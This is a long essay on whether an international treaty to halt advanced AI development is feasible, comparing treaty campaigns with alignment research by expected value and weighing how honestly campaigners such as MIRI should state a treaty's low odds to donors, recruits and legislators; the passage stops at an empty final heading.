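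Suppose half of all treaties collapse. A pessimist thinks a treaty would cut the risk from 99% to 40% if it held, and raise it to 99.9% if it didn't. That averages about 70%, so she wants the treaty. An optimist thinks it would cut the risk from 10% to 4% if it held, but raise it to 30% if it didn't. That averages 17%, so he is better off without one. They should vote differently even though they agree about how likely the treaty is to collapse, and could agree about everything politicians will do.

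Overestimating the risk of doom doesn't always make the treaty look better than research. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible will expect little from another $10 million of research, but should also expect little from another ten years of it. The treaty is much better than research only if alignment is too hard to solve in the time available without a halt, but possible to solve during one. Dickens, MIRI and Kokotajlo all believe something like this. MIRI's case for a treaty is weaker if a halt would have to last for a century.

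### Splitting the effort

A large funder doesn't have to pick one route. If the first $10 million for the treaty raises its chance by half a point, the next $10 million might raise it by only a quarter of a point, because the campaign has already hired the best lobbyists and met the friendliest legislators. With the same side effects as before, the second $10 million is worth

0.25 × (0.60 − 0.10) − 0.05 = 0.075

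percentage points. Research is a bigger field, so it would still offer about 0.16. A funder with $20 million should therefore give half to each, even though the treaty was the better choice for the first half.

Dickens's $40,000 is too small to use up the best opportunity at PauseAI US, so if a dollar does the most good there, all of the money should go there. Splitting it might reassure him that he had backed a winner, but it wouldn't make humanity safer. The same reasoning applies to a recruit deciding how to use their one career.

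Some work helps more than one route. Herd concentrates on explaining how hard alignment is, because experts would have to agree about that before governments accepted a halt, and researchers need to understand it if there is no halt. If $10 million of this work raised the treaty's chance of success by 0.2 points and that of alignment research by 0.1, it would be worth 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.18 points. That is more than the research in the first example would be worth, although this work does less for each route than specialised work would.

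Splitting effort among several routes doesn't justify including one whose side effects outweigh its benefits. If MacAskill's worries about the halt demand are right, adding that demand to a long list of better ideas would make the list worse.

### When the probabilities are too small

Many people distrust calculations that multiply a tiny chance by an enormous benefit, because such calculations can justify almost anything. One very pessimistic commenter on *AI 2040* wrote that only a miracle could save humanity, and that if he had to guess, it might be the arrival of friendly aliens. Someone could ask for $10 million to build a beacon for the aliens and claim that it would raise humanity's chance of survival by one in a million, and nobody could prove the figure wrong.

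The treaty isn't in that position, because a 2% chance is small but ordinary. People insure against less likely events, and the AI 2040 team gives a rival treaty a 5–20% chance. The tiny size of one person's share of the effect isn't a problem in itself either. If $10 million adds half a percentage point, a $1,000 donation adds about one chance in two million, roughly what a single vote can be worth in a big election. Voting still makes sense because millions of votes together decide the result. The case for donating depends on whether anyone has good evidence about the combined effect of the donations.

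Such evidence gets scarce quickly as the probabilities shrink. Testing a claim that something works 2% of the time takes about 150 comparable attempts, because if the claim were true, that many failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Testing a claim of one in a thousand takes about 3,000. There have never been 3,000 campaigns for anything like an AI treaty, and there probably haven't been 150. It is therefore reasonable to start worrying when the combined effect is about one in a thousand, or 0.1 percentage points. Well below that, the answer depends almost entirely on the guesses used to calculate it.

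Comparing many long shots makes the problem worse. Suppose ten routes are each worth 0.05 points, and a funder's estimates are typically off by 0.1 points in either direction. On average, the route that looks best to her will seem worth about 0.20 points, four times its true value, because it is the one she has overrated most. This error could lead someone to alignment research as easily as to a treaty campaign.

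The worked example is close to this limit. Half a percentage point is one chance in 200, which a funder might be able to estimate within a factor of two or three. But the treaty led by only 0.04 points, and it lost that lead when its side effects changed by 0.1 points. Nobody can measure differences that small, so the donor should treat 0.20 and 0.16 as a tie. In that case, the mathematician should probably do the research and the retired arms-control negotiator should work on the treaty.

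## Testing whether "feasible" only renames a last resort

Suppose someone gives alignment research a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a treaty a 2% chance. The research then goes badly, and she lowers its chance to 1%. The treaty is now her best plan, but she still gives it a 2% chance. She hasn't learned anything about treaties that would justify starting to call it "viable".

A critic could say that MIRI only gave a last resort a more encouraging name. Its leaders preferred alignment research for years because they thought the obstacles to a treaty were obvious. After losing hope in the research, they began to call a treaty the "most viable path", but losing hope in research isn't evidence that a treaty is feasible.

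Believing that alignment is hopeless can even be a reason against a treaty, because a halt is worth less if researchers could never solve the problem in the extra time.

### MIRI's two reasons

MIRI's January 2024 update gives two reasons for the change of plan. MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the "moderate success" of its communications had given it more hope for that approach. Only the second reason is relevant to a treaty's chances of success. The first only makes a treaty rank higher relative to technical research.

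A treaty could become more likely if governments were pessimistic about alignment, since a president who thinks nobody can control superintelligence has a good reason to stop building it. But MIRI can't change a president's mind just by becoming more pessimistic itself.

The timing is evidence against the critic. MIRI gave up on its main research push in December 2020. If despair alone had been enough to make it favor a treaty, it would probably have started praising treaties in 2021. Instead it spent more than two years looking for a plan, and turned to a treaty only after the public reaction of 2023. The critic can reply that after searching that long, people are likely to overrate the first promising plan they find.

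Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 2022 alignment research had a 10% chance of success and a treaty had a 1% chance. In 2023, research fell to 2%, and the public reaction to Yudkowsky's *TIME* article raised the treaty to 3%. The treaty then came first only because both changes happened, so the public reaction mattered. But if research had fallen to 0.5%, the treaty would have come first even without that reaction. MIRI didn't publish numbers, so an outsider can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

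### How much the public reaction proves

MIRI's evidence about the public reaction all comes from 2023. Besides the *TIME* article and the Senate forum, MIRI cites a good response to Yudkowsky's interview on the podcast *Bankless*, and public warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

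This is good evidence that people will listen, but much weaker evidence that governments will agree to a halt. The one-sentence statement didn't ask for a halt, and the companies whose leaders signed it went on building more powerful models.

How much the reaction should raise anyone's estimate depends on how often the public gets alarmed without a treaty following. Suppose a treaty had a 1% chance beforehand, and such a reaction had a 90% chance if a treaty was on its way and a 30% chance if it wasn't. The reaction then triples the odds from 1:99 to 3:99, or a chance of about 3%. If the reaction had a 60% chance without a treaty, the new chance is only about 1.5%. The lower figure seems more realistic to me as a starting point, because people often worry for decades about things that governments never ban, such as nuclear weapons, which have frightened people since 1945 and which nine countries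 still have.

MIRI was suitably modest about this, writing that public opinion would have to shift further and that the situation looked only "a little less bleak" than a year earlier. In the April 2024 newsletter, MIRI's Harlan Stewart wrote that the institute had become "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" about agreements between governments. That phrase fairly describes a rise from 1% to 1.5%, or even to 3%.

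Better evidence has appeared since then, because the bill to ban superintelligence, the talks between the United States and China, and Trump's refusal to slow down all concern what governments might do. A campaigner who says that a treaty has become more feasible since 2022 should cite the bill and the talks, and admit that Trump's position is evidence against that claim.

MIRI's pessimism about alignment is also hard to reconcile with its hope for a treaty. In *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, Seth Herd says much of that pessimism rests on human weakness. As he describes MIRI's view, alignment might turn out to be fairly easy and people might still get it wrong, because teams develop rivalries and competition drives brilliant people to do stupid things. The same people might also fail to keep a treaty for thirty years. MIRI could answer that stopping is much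 easier than building something that has to work the first time. That answer is convincing for the first year of a halt, but less so for decades of inspections.

### Could states halt AI if they chose to?

In *The feasibility issue*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Southwood includes "viable" and "achievable" among the other words people use for "feasible". He notes that people usually assume an infeasible idea doesn't belong among the options they are considering. Calling a treaty feasible therefore helps persuade people to consider it, even if they think it unlikely.

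In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from the rough idea that something is feasible if we could bring it about, which they divide into two tests. Something fails the binary test if a hard constraint, such as a law of physics, rules it out. The scalar test measures how likely someone would be to succeed if they tried, given softer obstacles such as the economy, existing institutions and culture.

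A halt passes the binary test, since no law of physics prevents governments from closing data centres. But nearly everything passes it, including world peace. The ban on research is the part of a halt most likely to fail the test. *Understanding Political Feasibility* (Lawford-Smith 2012) allows for hard constraints that may disappear later. For example, someone who speaks only English can't speak Portuguese today but could learn. If nobody can yet check whether a country is secretly doing AI research, a research ban that depends on such checks isn't feasible yet.

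*Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (Brennan and Southwood, 2007) sets a higher standard for feasibility, a "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". Someone with no medical training might repair a patient's brain by luck, so the operation is possible for them but not feasible. A lazy father could easily go to his daughter's hockey game, so his going is feasible even though he will almost certainly stay in bed.

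By this standard, whether states could halt AI if they chose to depends mostly on whether inspectors could catch violations. If the United States and China both tried, they could probably stop the largest training runs, though perhaps not the research. A critic who says only that Trump would never sign is pointing to unwillingness, like the lazy father's, and hasn't shown that a halt is infeasible in Brennan and Southwood's sense.

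David Estlund's *Precis of Utopophobia* (2020) distinguishes being unwilling to do something from being unable to do it. Estlund says he will never dance like a chicken during a lecture, although he easily could. He also imagines a selfish man called Bill who dumps his rubbish and says he can't bring himself to take it to the kerb. That doesn't excuse Bill, and it wouldn't excuse anyone else even if everyone said the same. Similarly, even if every government is too competitive to halt AI, they may all still have a duty to halt it.

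A treaty campaigner should be careful with this argument, though. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, says a person is able to do something if she would tend to succeed "were she to try and not give up". Giving up is one of the most likely ways a long halt would end, and this definition leaves out that risk. Lawford-Smith asks whether the result would be reasonably stable, which is closer to what a funder needs to know.

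Estlund is also defending standards of justice, not practical plans. He says an institutional proposal is "worthless" if it ignores how people will actually behave. In one of his examples, a professor ought to accept a book review and write it, but will never write it. Perhaps he ought to turn it down, because accepting would only make things worse. Similarly, perhaps a government shouldn't dismantle its data centres under a treaty it knows its rival will break. Estlund's argument supports the claim that governments ought to halt, but it gives little support to a request for $10 million to make them do it.

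In *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, David Wiens objects to the whole approach. He argues that if we assume people try, we overlook whatever stops them from trying. For a treaty, that means company lobbying, the money to be made from AI, and suspicion between Washington and Beijing. A donor worries most about these obstacles, so she learns little from a test that leaves them out.

Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, tries to fix another problem. If everyone on Earth tried to touch their nose next Tuesday, nearly all of them would succeed, but it would be silly to call this feasible, because they can't all know that they should do it. She therefore requires that people be able to know their part, and that some incentive would get them to do it. She imagines two people in separate rooms, each with 1,000 numbered buttons. They can save a life only by pressing the same number, and they can't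 communicate. They might save it by luck, but on her account doing so isn't feasible.

American and Chinese officials are in a much better position, because they can talk to each other and MIRI has published a draft setting out what each side would have to do. The *If Anyone Builds It* website relies on survival as the incentive. It says stopping isn't "actually unrealistic" if leaders come to believe in the danger, and accepts that they might not. But Stemplowska counts any incentive we can conceive of, even immortality, so an action can pass her test and still be extremely unlikely, as she says of ending child prostitution.

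### Feasible for whom?

States can't choose anything as a group unless they have some way of deciding together. Southwood points out that most theories of feasibility assume a single agent, and so have trouble with coalitions of states. We could ask instead whether each state can do its part. But even if each can, they may still be unable to work together.

Lawford-Smith uses the example of a carbon-neutral world. It is possible, since every country could take steps towards it, but she doesn't want to call it feasible because that would ignore how hard it is for countries to act together. A halt needs fewer countries to take the lead, but it has the same problem.

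She solves this by specifying whose action we are asking about. Other people's unwillingness then counts as an obstacle, but the agent's own unwillingness doesn't. It is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave the country, because he only has to decide to. It isn't very feasible for Australia to take them in as immigrants, because that depends on Kim.

The same halt can therefore be very feasible for one group and barely feasible for another. Here are some invented numbers:

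- If the American and Chinese governments both tried, a halt would have a 60% chance of working.
- If only the American government were sure to try, there would be a 30% chance of China joining in, so a halt would have a 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% chance.
- If the campaign did its best, there would be a 10% chance of the American government trying, so a halt would have a 0.18 × 0.1 = 1.8% chance.

(This ignores the possibility that China tries first.) Someone who says that states could halt AI if they chose to is talking about the 60%. A donor should care about the 1.8% and how much of it is due to her money. Brennan and Southwood warn that the word "we" makes it easy to switch between groups without noticing.

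Lawford-Smith thinks a plan with low feasibility can be worth pursuing if success would be good enough, so the 1.8% isn't a reason to give up. She thinks feasibility should usually be one consideration among several, and should rule a plan out only when success is impossible.

### A reviewer with no alternative

A semi-outsider who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* thought the book's remedy was far too small for its warning. The reviewer wrote that a treaty "cannot do the thing they ask" and compared the proposal to announcing that drug cartels are about to fight a war on your street, then asking the homeowners' association to pass a resolution against violence.

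A commenter asked whether the reviewer could offer another way to ensure that nobody builds superintelligence. The commenter said that without one, someone would build it and we could only pray that alignment had worked. The reviewer replied, "No, I can't", and suggested that the book might have been called *Everyone's Going to Die* if it had taken a more realistic view of politics.

The commenter's question is a good one to ask about the ranking, but it doesn't show that a treaty could work. The lack of a workable alternative doesn't make a treaty more likely to succeed, so the reviewer can consistently say that both a treaty and everything else would fail.

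The reviewer mentioned some measures that would at least match the size of the threat. One was a world government that bans AI. Another was to keep everyone who knows how to build AI confined to monasteries without technology, and to accept the risk of nuclear war with China. The reviewer didn't expect either to work, but said that "at least they could work out". This is hard to reconcile with dismissing a treaty. If a world government could work out, so could an agreement between a few governments, which is much easier to arrange.

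Another commenter made roughly this point. On their reading, the book asks only for the United States, China and perhaps Russia to agree to bomb any data centre they can't monitor. They thought such an agreement was unlikely but would take far less effort than a world government. This is a better reply than asking for an alternative, because it is about the treaty itself.

The reviewer's best objection was that someone will build AI as long as it is profitable, and nobody in the discussion explained how to make it unprofitable. If that is right, a treaty might fail even if governments tried, so it wouldn't be feasible by Brennan and Southwood's standard either. The lack of other plans doesn't help us judge whether MIRI's inspections and sanctions would be enough to enforce a treaty.

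Herd avoids this confusion when he describes MIRI's position. He says, while making clear that he doesn't speak for MIRI, that its leaders know a shutdown probably won't work and that "it's just the least-doomed strategy in their world model." He is no more hopeful than the reviewer, since he saw "almost zero chance" that humanity would give up the prize of strong AI. But he doesn't think the low odds make MIRI irrational.

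"In their world model" matters as much as "least-doomed", because a high estimate of doom doesn't by itself put the treaty first. Herd thinks that if alignment is very hard, we have to shut AI development down or we will probably die, but if it is easier, we should mainly work on alignment. One person who replied to him thought this was too simple. Someone could expect a catastrophe and still think government involvement would make it more likely, or could think the risk is low and still want governments to end the race.

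### Sorting the campaign's words

"Least-doomed" and "most viable" can describe the same plan, but a listener will probably guess much better odds from "most viable". The most viable plan may still not be viable, just as the cheapest flat in Monaco is still expensive.

Here is what the campaign's phrases can truthfully mean, and what a listener might wrongly take from them.

| Phrase | True if | What a listener might wrongly conclude |
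|---|---|---|
| "Most viable path" | Every other known plan is worse | The plan will probably work |
| "More hopeful (relatively speaking)" | The chances have risen from a low level | The chances are now good |
| "Possible to enact" | Governments could adopt it | Governments are close to adopting it |
| "A feasible deal" | The United States and China could carry it out if both tried | They will probably try |
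| Not "actually unrealistic" | Leaders who believed in the danger could stop | Leaders will come to believe in it |

"Achievable" has the same problem as "feasible". A campaigner who uses either word should say who could achieve the treaty and what they would have to do first.

MIRI has used "feasible" in different ways. The phrase "not politically feasible at this time" seems to count governments' unwillingness as an obstacle. The phrase "a feasible deal", from a month later, doesn't seem to, since neither the United States nor China had agreed to one. Someone who read both might think the politics had changed in a month. It would be clearer to say, "Inspectors could probably enforce most of this, but neither government is willing yet."

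The charge of relabelling is therefore only partly fair to MIRI. MIRI had some evidence, though not much, that a treaty had become more likely, and "most viable" has always been a claim about how a treaty ranks against other options. The charge is fair against anyone who calls a treaty feasible and, when asked why, talks only about how badly alignment research is going.

### Would it still be feasible if something better came along?

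A reader can test a campaigner by asking whether the treaty would still be feasible if researchers discovered tomorrow that they could probably align a superintelligence after all, and no government had heard about it yet.

Someone who meant that governments could carry out a treaty if they tried should say yes, because nothing about chips, inspectors or governments has changed. Someone who says a treaty was never realistic was using "feasible" to mean "the best we have left". The discovery has to be secret in this example because a public one would give governments less reason to halt, which would actually make a treaty less likely.

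The campaigner may well lose interest in the treaty without failing the test. In the discussion under MIRI's strategy update, someone defending its message wrote that they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" if they didn't expect alignment to come too late. They were saying how much they would want a treaty, not whether governments could carry one out.

The question may become a practical one. Another reader of the update thought that people might solve alignment within ten years. This reader argued that perhaps only ten to twenty people had tried original approaches, and that science sometimes advances suddenly, as it did when Einstein published special relativity.

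Suppose instead that the most promising alignment project fails, and again no government hears about it. A campaigner who then says a treaty has become more realistic should be able to explain what changed in Washington or Beijing.

People who oppose a halt can fail a similar test. A reader could ask Amodei, who calls a halt both infeasible and undesirable, whether he would still call it infeasible if he wanted one. If so, he should be able to name an obstacle that doesn't depend on companies like his refusing to stop.

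## Deciding what to tell people about the odds

A campaigner can use the word "feasible" correctly and still leave a donor thinking a treaty will probably happen. It helps to separate three duties when judging whether she has done anything wrong. The first is not to lie, which means not saying what she believes is false. The second is not to mislead people by using true statements to give them false beliefs. The third is to volunteer what a listener needs to know, even if he hasn't asked.

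A campaigner owes it to everyone not to lie or mislead. She can't owe everyone every relevant fact, so the hard part is deciding whom she should tell about the treaty's odds without being asked.

### True words that give a false impression

Paul Grice denied that people can intend what they don't expect to do, but he is better known for explaining how speakers communicate more than their words mean. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), he imagines a professor writing a reference for a student who wants a job in philosophy. The professor mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance. Anyone who reads the letter will conclude that the student isn't much good at philosophy, because the professor must know more and must have had a reason for leaving it out. Grice called this kind of unspoken message an implicature.

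An implicature is something a speaker suggests without asserting, so he can cancel it without contradicting himself. "Some of the guests have left" suggests that others are still there, but he can add, "In fact, they all have." This gives a rough test for campaign slogans. "We need a treaty, though we probably won't get one" sounds as normal as "I need a holiday, though I won't get one this year," so someone who says "we need a treaty" has asserted nothing about the odds and implied very little.

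"This is how we survive, though we probably won't" is also consistent, but the second half is surprising because the first half suggests that we will survive. When a mountain guide says "this is how we get down", her party expects to get down. If a campaigner gives a treaty a 3% chance and says "this is how we survive", her statement may be true, but many of her listeners will wrongly conclude that the treaty is likely to succeed.

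The meaning of a statement also depends on where it appears. "We need a treaty" is an opinion about policy in a newspaper headline, but above a donation form it suggests that donations have a worthwhile chance of helping to get one.

Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading someone is generally no better than lying to them, though many people feel that it is. In one example, a man wants to kill a guest who has a severe peanut allergy, so he cooks her dinner in peanut oil. When she asks about peanuts, he replies that he didn't put any in. His answer is true, but that doesn't make him any less of a murderer. Saul allows for exceptions, such as in a courtroom, where everyone expects the other side to choose its words carefully. But if she is broadly right, a campaigner can't excuse a misleading web page by pointing out that every sentence on it is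 true.

It is harder to judge a campaigner who says nothing about the odds. A shopkeeper doesn't have to tell customers that the shop next door is cheaper, but a surgeon does have to tell a patient that an operation usually fails, because the patient is relying on her, has a lot to lose and can't easily find out for himself. The more a campaigner asks of someone, the more her position resembles the surgeon's.

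### "An incredible longshot"

On 29 May 2024 Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, published the strategy in which MIRI promised to be blunt. "We are simply telling the truth as we know it", she wrote. She said persuading governments would not be easy, but she didn't say how likely MIRI was to succeed. She also invited good communicators to apply for jobs and mentioned that MIRI would be raising money later that year for the first time in five years.

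Duleba discussed the odds in the comments, replying to a reader who had pointed out that algorithms keep improving. She stressed that she wasn't speaking for Soares or Yudkowsky. She said that if powerful people really understood the danger, they could adapt the rules as algorithms improved. Yudkowsky had more hope in political solutions than a few years earlier, she said, but as she understood him, he still didn't feel hopeful that they would work. "Our policy proposals are an incredible longshot", she wrote. She added that even a little extra time might be enough for the work on human intelligence that Yudkowsky hopes for.

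The reply was that this admission was crucial to the strategy statement, at least for people who knew the background, because a long-shot strategy looks very different from one whose authors expect to achieve at least useful parts of their goals. Duleba called this a reasonable point. She said that MIRI had been pretty clear about the odds in January and that she had linked to that post, but that perhaps she should have repeated it. According to a follow-up on MIRI's behalf, "we mostly just expect to die", but MIRI would keep trying while it could see any viable path.

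The reader was right. "Will not be easy" is a weak description of something Duleba considered an incredible long shot. She hadn't lied or hidden anything, since she answered frankly and had linked to a post that gave the odds. But the wording mattered more because she was also addressing possible employees and donors, and few of them would have read hundreds of comments to find the odds.

Commenters on the same post also debated whether MIRI should say that misaligned AI would kill "everyone", given some chance that it would keep a few people alive. Duleba didn't think it was worth explaining such exotic possibilities to most audiences. One reader objected that a "straight shooter" doesn't withhold information out of distrust for his audience's reasoning. Another suggested a useful standard called "onion honesty", which lets a speaker simplify the outer layer of a message as long as nobody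 who looks deeper would be surprised by what she left out.

A campaign's statements about the treaty's odds could easily fail this onion test. A volunteer who had spent a year lobbying for "the most viable path" might well be surprised to learn that MIRI's staff mostly expected to die. Passing the test may not be enough. A critic of onion honesty pointed out that a clever speaker can pass it while choosing facts that lead the audience to the decision she wants, when she ought to be helping them decide for themselves.

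### What the campaigns publish

Other campaign texts vary in how much they reveal about the odds. A text states the odds if it gives a rough likelihood of success, and hints at them if it only acknowledges obstacles. The texts below are MIRI's draft agreement and its summaries, MIRI's page on how to get involved, Yudkowsky's 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, and the book website's *March to Stop Superintelligence*, along with two texts from other groups. These are ControlAI's *How You Can Help* and PauseAI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an invitation to readings of the book.

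| Text | What readers learn | The odds |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, January 2024 update | Policy work is "very unlikely to save us" | Stated |
| MIRI, May 2024 strategy | Persuading governments "will not be easy" | Hinted at |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 draft | The political will doesn't exist yet | Hinted at |
| MIRI, April 2026 summary of its governance paper | A halt may not be "politically feasible at this time" | Hinted at |
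| MIRI, May 2026 summary of the draft | States probably won't go straight to this agreement | Hinted at |
| *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* | Stopping the spread of a dangerous technology "can be done", though "not easily" | Hinted at |
| MIRI, how to get involved | A pause is "our best chance of survival" | Absent |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, march page | People have stopped technological races before and "can do it again" | Absent |
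| ControlAI, how to help | "We can prevent extinction if we act now" | Absent from the appeal |
| PauseAI, book events | People can use their voices to support a treaty | Absent from the invitation |

Only the January 2024 update states the odds, and MIRI wrote it for readers who already knew the organisation and its arguments. The other documents only hint at the odds, and the hints are hard to turn into an estimate. Scher and colleagues, for example, write that the agreement won't be implemented "tomorrow" and that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt. A reader could accept both statements and put the chance of a treaty by 2035 at either 1% or 50%.

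In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky says he spelled out that states might have to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike partly because some people would otherwise make something up. The same reasoning supports being more explicit about the odds, since people also make those up when nobody supplies them. A supporter who has marched for other causes may assume that a campaign this confident has a decent chance.

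The requests in the four texts without odds are mostly small, such as emailing a politician or spending an evening at a book reading. The march is the most ambitious, but people pledge to go to Washington only if 100,000 others pledge too. The organisers explain that a small march can send the wrong message, and that they will try other strategies if they don't reach their target. At the end of May 2026 the page showed 1,056 pledges, about 1% of the target. Visitors could see that the march wasn't close to happening, and anyone who pledged would lose nothing if it never did. A campaign that makes its requests conditional has less need to explain the odds.

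Some campaigners may not believe the odds are low, so it would also be unfair to accuse every campaign of hiding them. ControlAI, for example, may think a ban has a good chance, in which case "we can prevent extinction if we act now" expresses its real view. The same sentence would be misleading if its staff privately expected to fail.

### The argument from candour

Several people who worry about AI have attacked their colleagues for concealing what they want. In a 2023 essay called "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy", Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture and his colleague Gabriel Alfour wrote that people kept telling them AI development ought to stop but that stopping it was infeasible. These people would therefore campaign for something milder and avoid mentioning a stop in case it damaged their credibility. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, because they define a liar as anyone who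 hides a belief in a way that predictably misleads others, whatever their intentions.

Leahy and Gabe complained that this silence made their work harder. Many safety researchers had publicly praised responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to add safeguards as its models become more capable. Politicians and investors then told Leahy and Gabe that most of the safety community thought companies could safely carry on. Everyone who kept quiet made stopping AI development look more extreme, which gave others a reason to keep quiet too.

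In the most popular reply, a commenter objected to the word "lying", writing that hiding a belief may be misleading but most people wouldn't call it a lie. If Saul is right, that distinction makes little moral difference. The commenter's better point was that campaigning for a second choice isn't dishonest in itself. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, as long as she doesn't conceal that she would prefer $20.

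Soares makes a more practical argument in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He recalls a dinner where he encouraged people to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official answered that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

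Soares thinks that timid requests also arouse suspicion. California's SB 1047 would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. Legislators weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. Soares thought politicians had suspected the bill was meant to protect big companies from competition, because people who really expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports. A friend who had helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder version might have become law. Soares admits that he can't tell from the veto which of them was right.

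Another critic doubts that strategic silence works, whether or not it is moral. To use it well, a campaigner would have to predict how allies and opponents will respond to her words, and then how everyone else will react to those responses. Activists who chanted "Defund the police" in 2020 hoped to make smaller reforms look moderate, but Republicans attributed the slogan to Democrats who had never supported it. According to *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, MIRI's staff don't conceal their true intentions and avoid plans that depend on reactions to reactions.

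### From the policy to its odds

All these critics want people to say openly which policy they favour. MIRI and the other treaty campaigners already do, so whether they should also be open about a treaty's chances is a separate question.

Leahy and Gabe's definition of lying seems to cover silence about the odds. If a campaigner's silence predictably leads people to think that a treaty will probably happen, and she thinks it probably won't, then by their standard she is lying. They might reply that talk of infeasibility stopped people from supporting a halt in the first place, so campaigners shouldn't add to it. But they also say that people should be honest even when they think honesty makes doom more likely. So she can't justify her silence by saying that the truth would hurt the campaign.

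Soares's reasons for distrusting timid requests also apply to the odds. A donor who reads that a treaty is "our best chance of survival", and later discovers that the staff expect to die, may wonder what else they left out. A campaigner who omits the odds because they would discourage people is guessing how people will react, and critics of strategic silence distrust that kind of guess.

Stating the odds would also make a campaign easier to check. A reader of MIRI's January 2024 update worried that MIRI would lose credibility if alignment turned out to be easy, and was told that people should trust MIRI less if it gets something that important wrong. Similarly, if MIRI gave a treaty a 3% chance and governments signed one two years later, people would have some evidence that MIRI is too gloomy about politics.

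Whether a campaign misleads people by not stating its odds of success depends on what they already believe. The campaign could check this easily by showing its web page to twenty strangers and asking what chance of success they think the staff would give. If the staff say 3%, a guess of 5% is close enough, but a guess of 40% means the page is misleading, even if it contains no forecast.

### The case for leaving the odds out

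There is also a good case for keeping quiet about low odds. Most people know that an advocate's job is to argue for something. A defence lawyer doesn't tell the jury that she expects to lose, and a candidate who is behind in the polls doesn't print them on her leaflets. Campaigners may also be poor forecasters. Understanding why alignment is hard doesn't necessarily make someone better than a newspaper columnist at predicting what the Chinese government will do.

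People also disagree about the odds, and the few published estimates are for different events. MIRI's staff probably disagree with one another too. If they published a single figure, it would look more precise than it is, and it might be the only thing journalists quoted.

Volunteering the odds can even mislead people, for the reason Grice gave. If a campaigner asks for help and adds that she will probably fail, her listener will wonder why she mentioned it. He may decide she is politely telling him not to bother. Or he may think that inspectors couldn't enforce a treaty, when she only meant that governments don't want one. Such predictions might also make failure slightly more likely if governments heard enough of them.

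But the lawyer speaks differently to her client than to the jury. Before he turns down a plea bargain, she has to tell him that he will probably be convicted, because he is about to risk years of his life on her advice. Donors and recruits are in the client's position. If the lawyer may be wrong, or other lawyers disagree, she should tell him how unsure she is, but he would still want to hear her view. A campaign whose staff disagree about the odds can likewise publish a range, such as 1% to 10%, and explain which event it refers to and why it is so low.

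Campaigners have to answer truthfully when someone asks about the odds, avoid phrases that suggest a good chance of success, and tell the odds to anyone who is about to take a serious risk on their advice. They don't have to include the odds in every message.

### A donor

A donor relies on the campaign to tell her what her money is likely to achieve, and she usually can't check what it says. She needs to know the campaign's own estimate of the odds, how it would use her money, and what that money would still have achieved if there were no treaty.

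A donor who usually gives to other causes may also assume, unless someone tells her otherwise, that a treaty campaign will produce the partial victories she is used to. Yudkowsky points out that activists who stop one coal-fired power station have kept some carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere even if they never stop another, but he says that shutting down 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly.

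MIRI (2025) warned in a fundraising appeal that its approach means "high variance and lots of stuff that doesn't pan out", and said that donors who want to buy a specific, known product should give it less. This is a fair warning about MIRI's projects in general, but someone giving to the treaty campaign needs one about the treaty, such as "We'll probably fail to get a treaty, but we think your money gives us a slightly better chance, and the shutdown laws we draft would be useful without one."

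The sentence doesn't state that the campaign is the best use of her money. A campaign should make that claim only if it has compared the marginal effects.

### A recruit giving up a career

A recruit can lose more than a donor. If an engineer leaves a research job at 30 and the campaign closes when she is 35, she may not be able to go back, and she will have missed five years of progress in her field. She relies on her recruiter for the odds and an honest opinion of whether she would be good at the work. She also needs to know how long the campaign can pay her.

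A recruiter should tell a candidate the odds in person before she accepts: "You'll probably spend years on this without seeing a treaty, so please don't resign unless that small chance is worth it to you." A link to an old strategy post isn't enough. If she hears about the odds in her second week, after she has resigned and moved to Washington, the information is no longer much use to her.

Some good candidates will turn the job down after hearing this. The campaign loses by it, but they were entitled to make that choice.

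### A legislator

Legislators often know more about a treaty's political chances than campaigners do. Congressman Brad Sherman developed a bill in consultation with Soares. He notes on his office's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* page that an earlier proposal for a pause came to nothing, "nor is any future pause likely", so a campaigner who didn't mention the odds to him would hardly have misled him.

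But he might rely on her for technical facts, such as whether inspectors could find hidden chips. He also needs to know what she really wants. If she says she wants only a kill switch, when she sees it as the first step to a halt, he may vote for something he would have opposed. If he asks whether she expects a treaty, she has to answer.

One reader of Leahy and Gabe's essay gave an example of how not to do this. In May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that he had once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then asked about its effect on jobs, and Altman answered that question. Gary Marcus, a researcher and another witness, pointed out that Altman hadn't told the senators his worst fear. Altman then said he feared causing "significant harm to the world", which was much vaguer than extinction.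 He may have said nothing false, but legislators were relying on him to tell them how bad he thought the danger was.

A treaty campaigner could tell a legislator, "I don't expect Washington and Beijing to agree to this soon, but inspectors could enforce most of it, and I'd like you to say publicly that you'd support a halt if China joined." This separates her forecast from the technical claim and asks for something he can do on his own. If he asks what "most of it" leaves out, she should say that the ban on research would be much harder to enforce.

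### A newspaper reader

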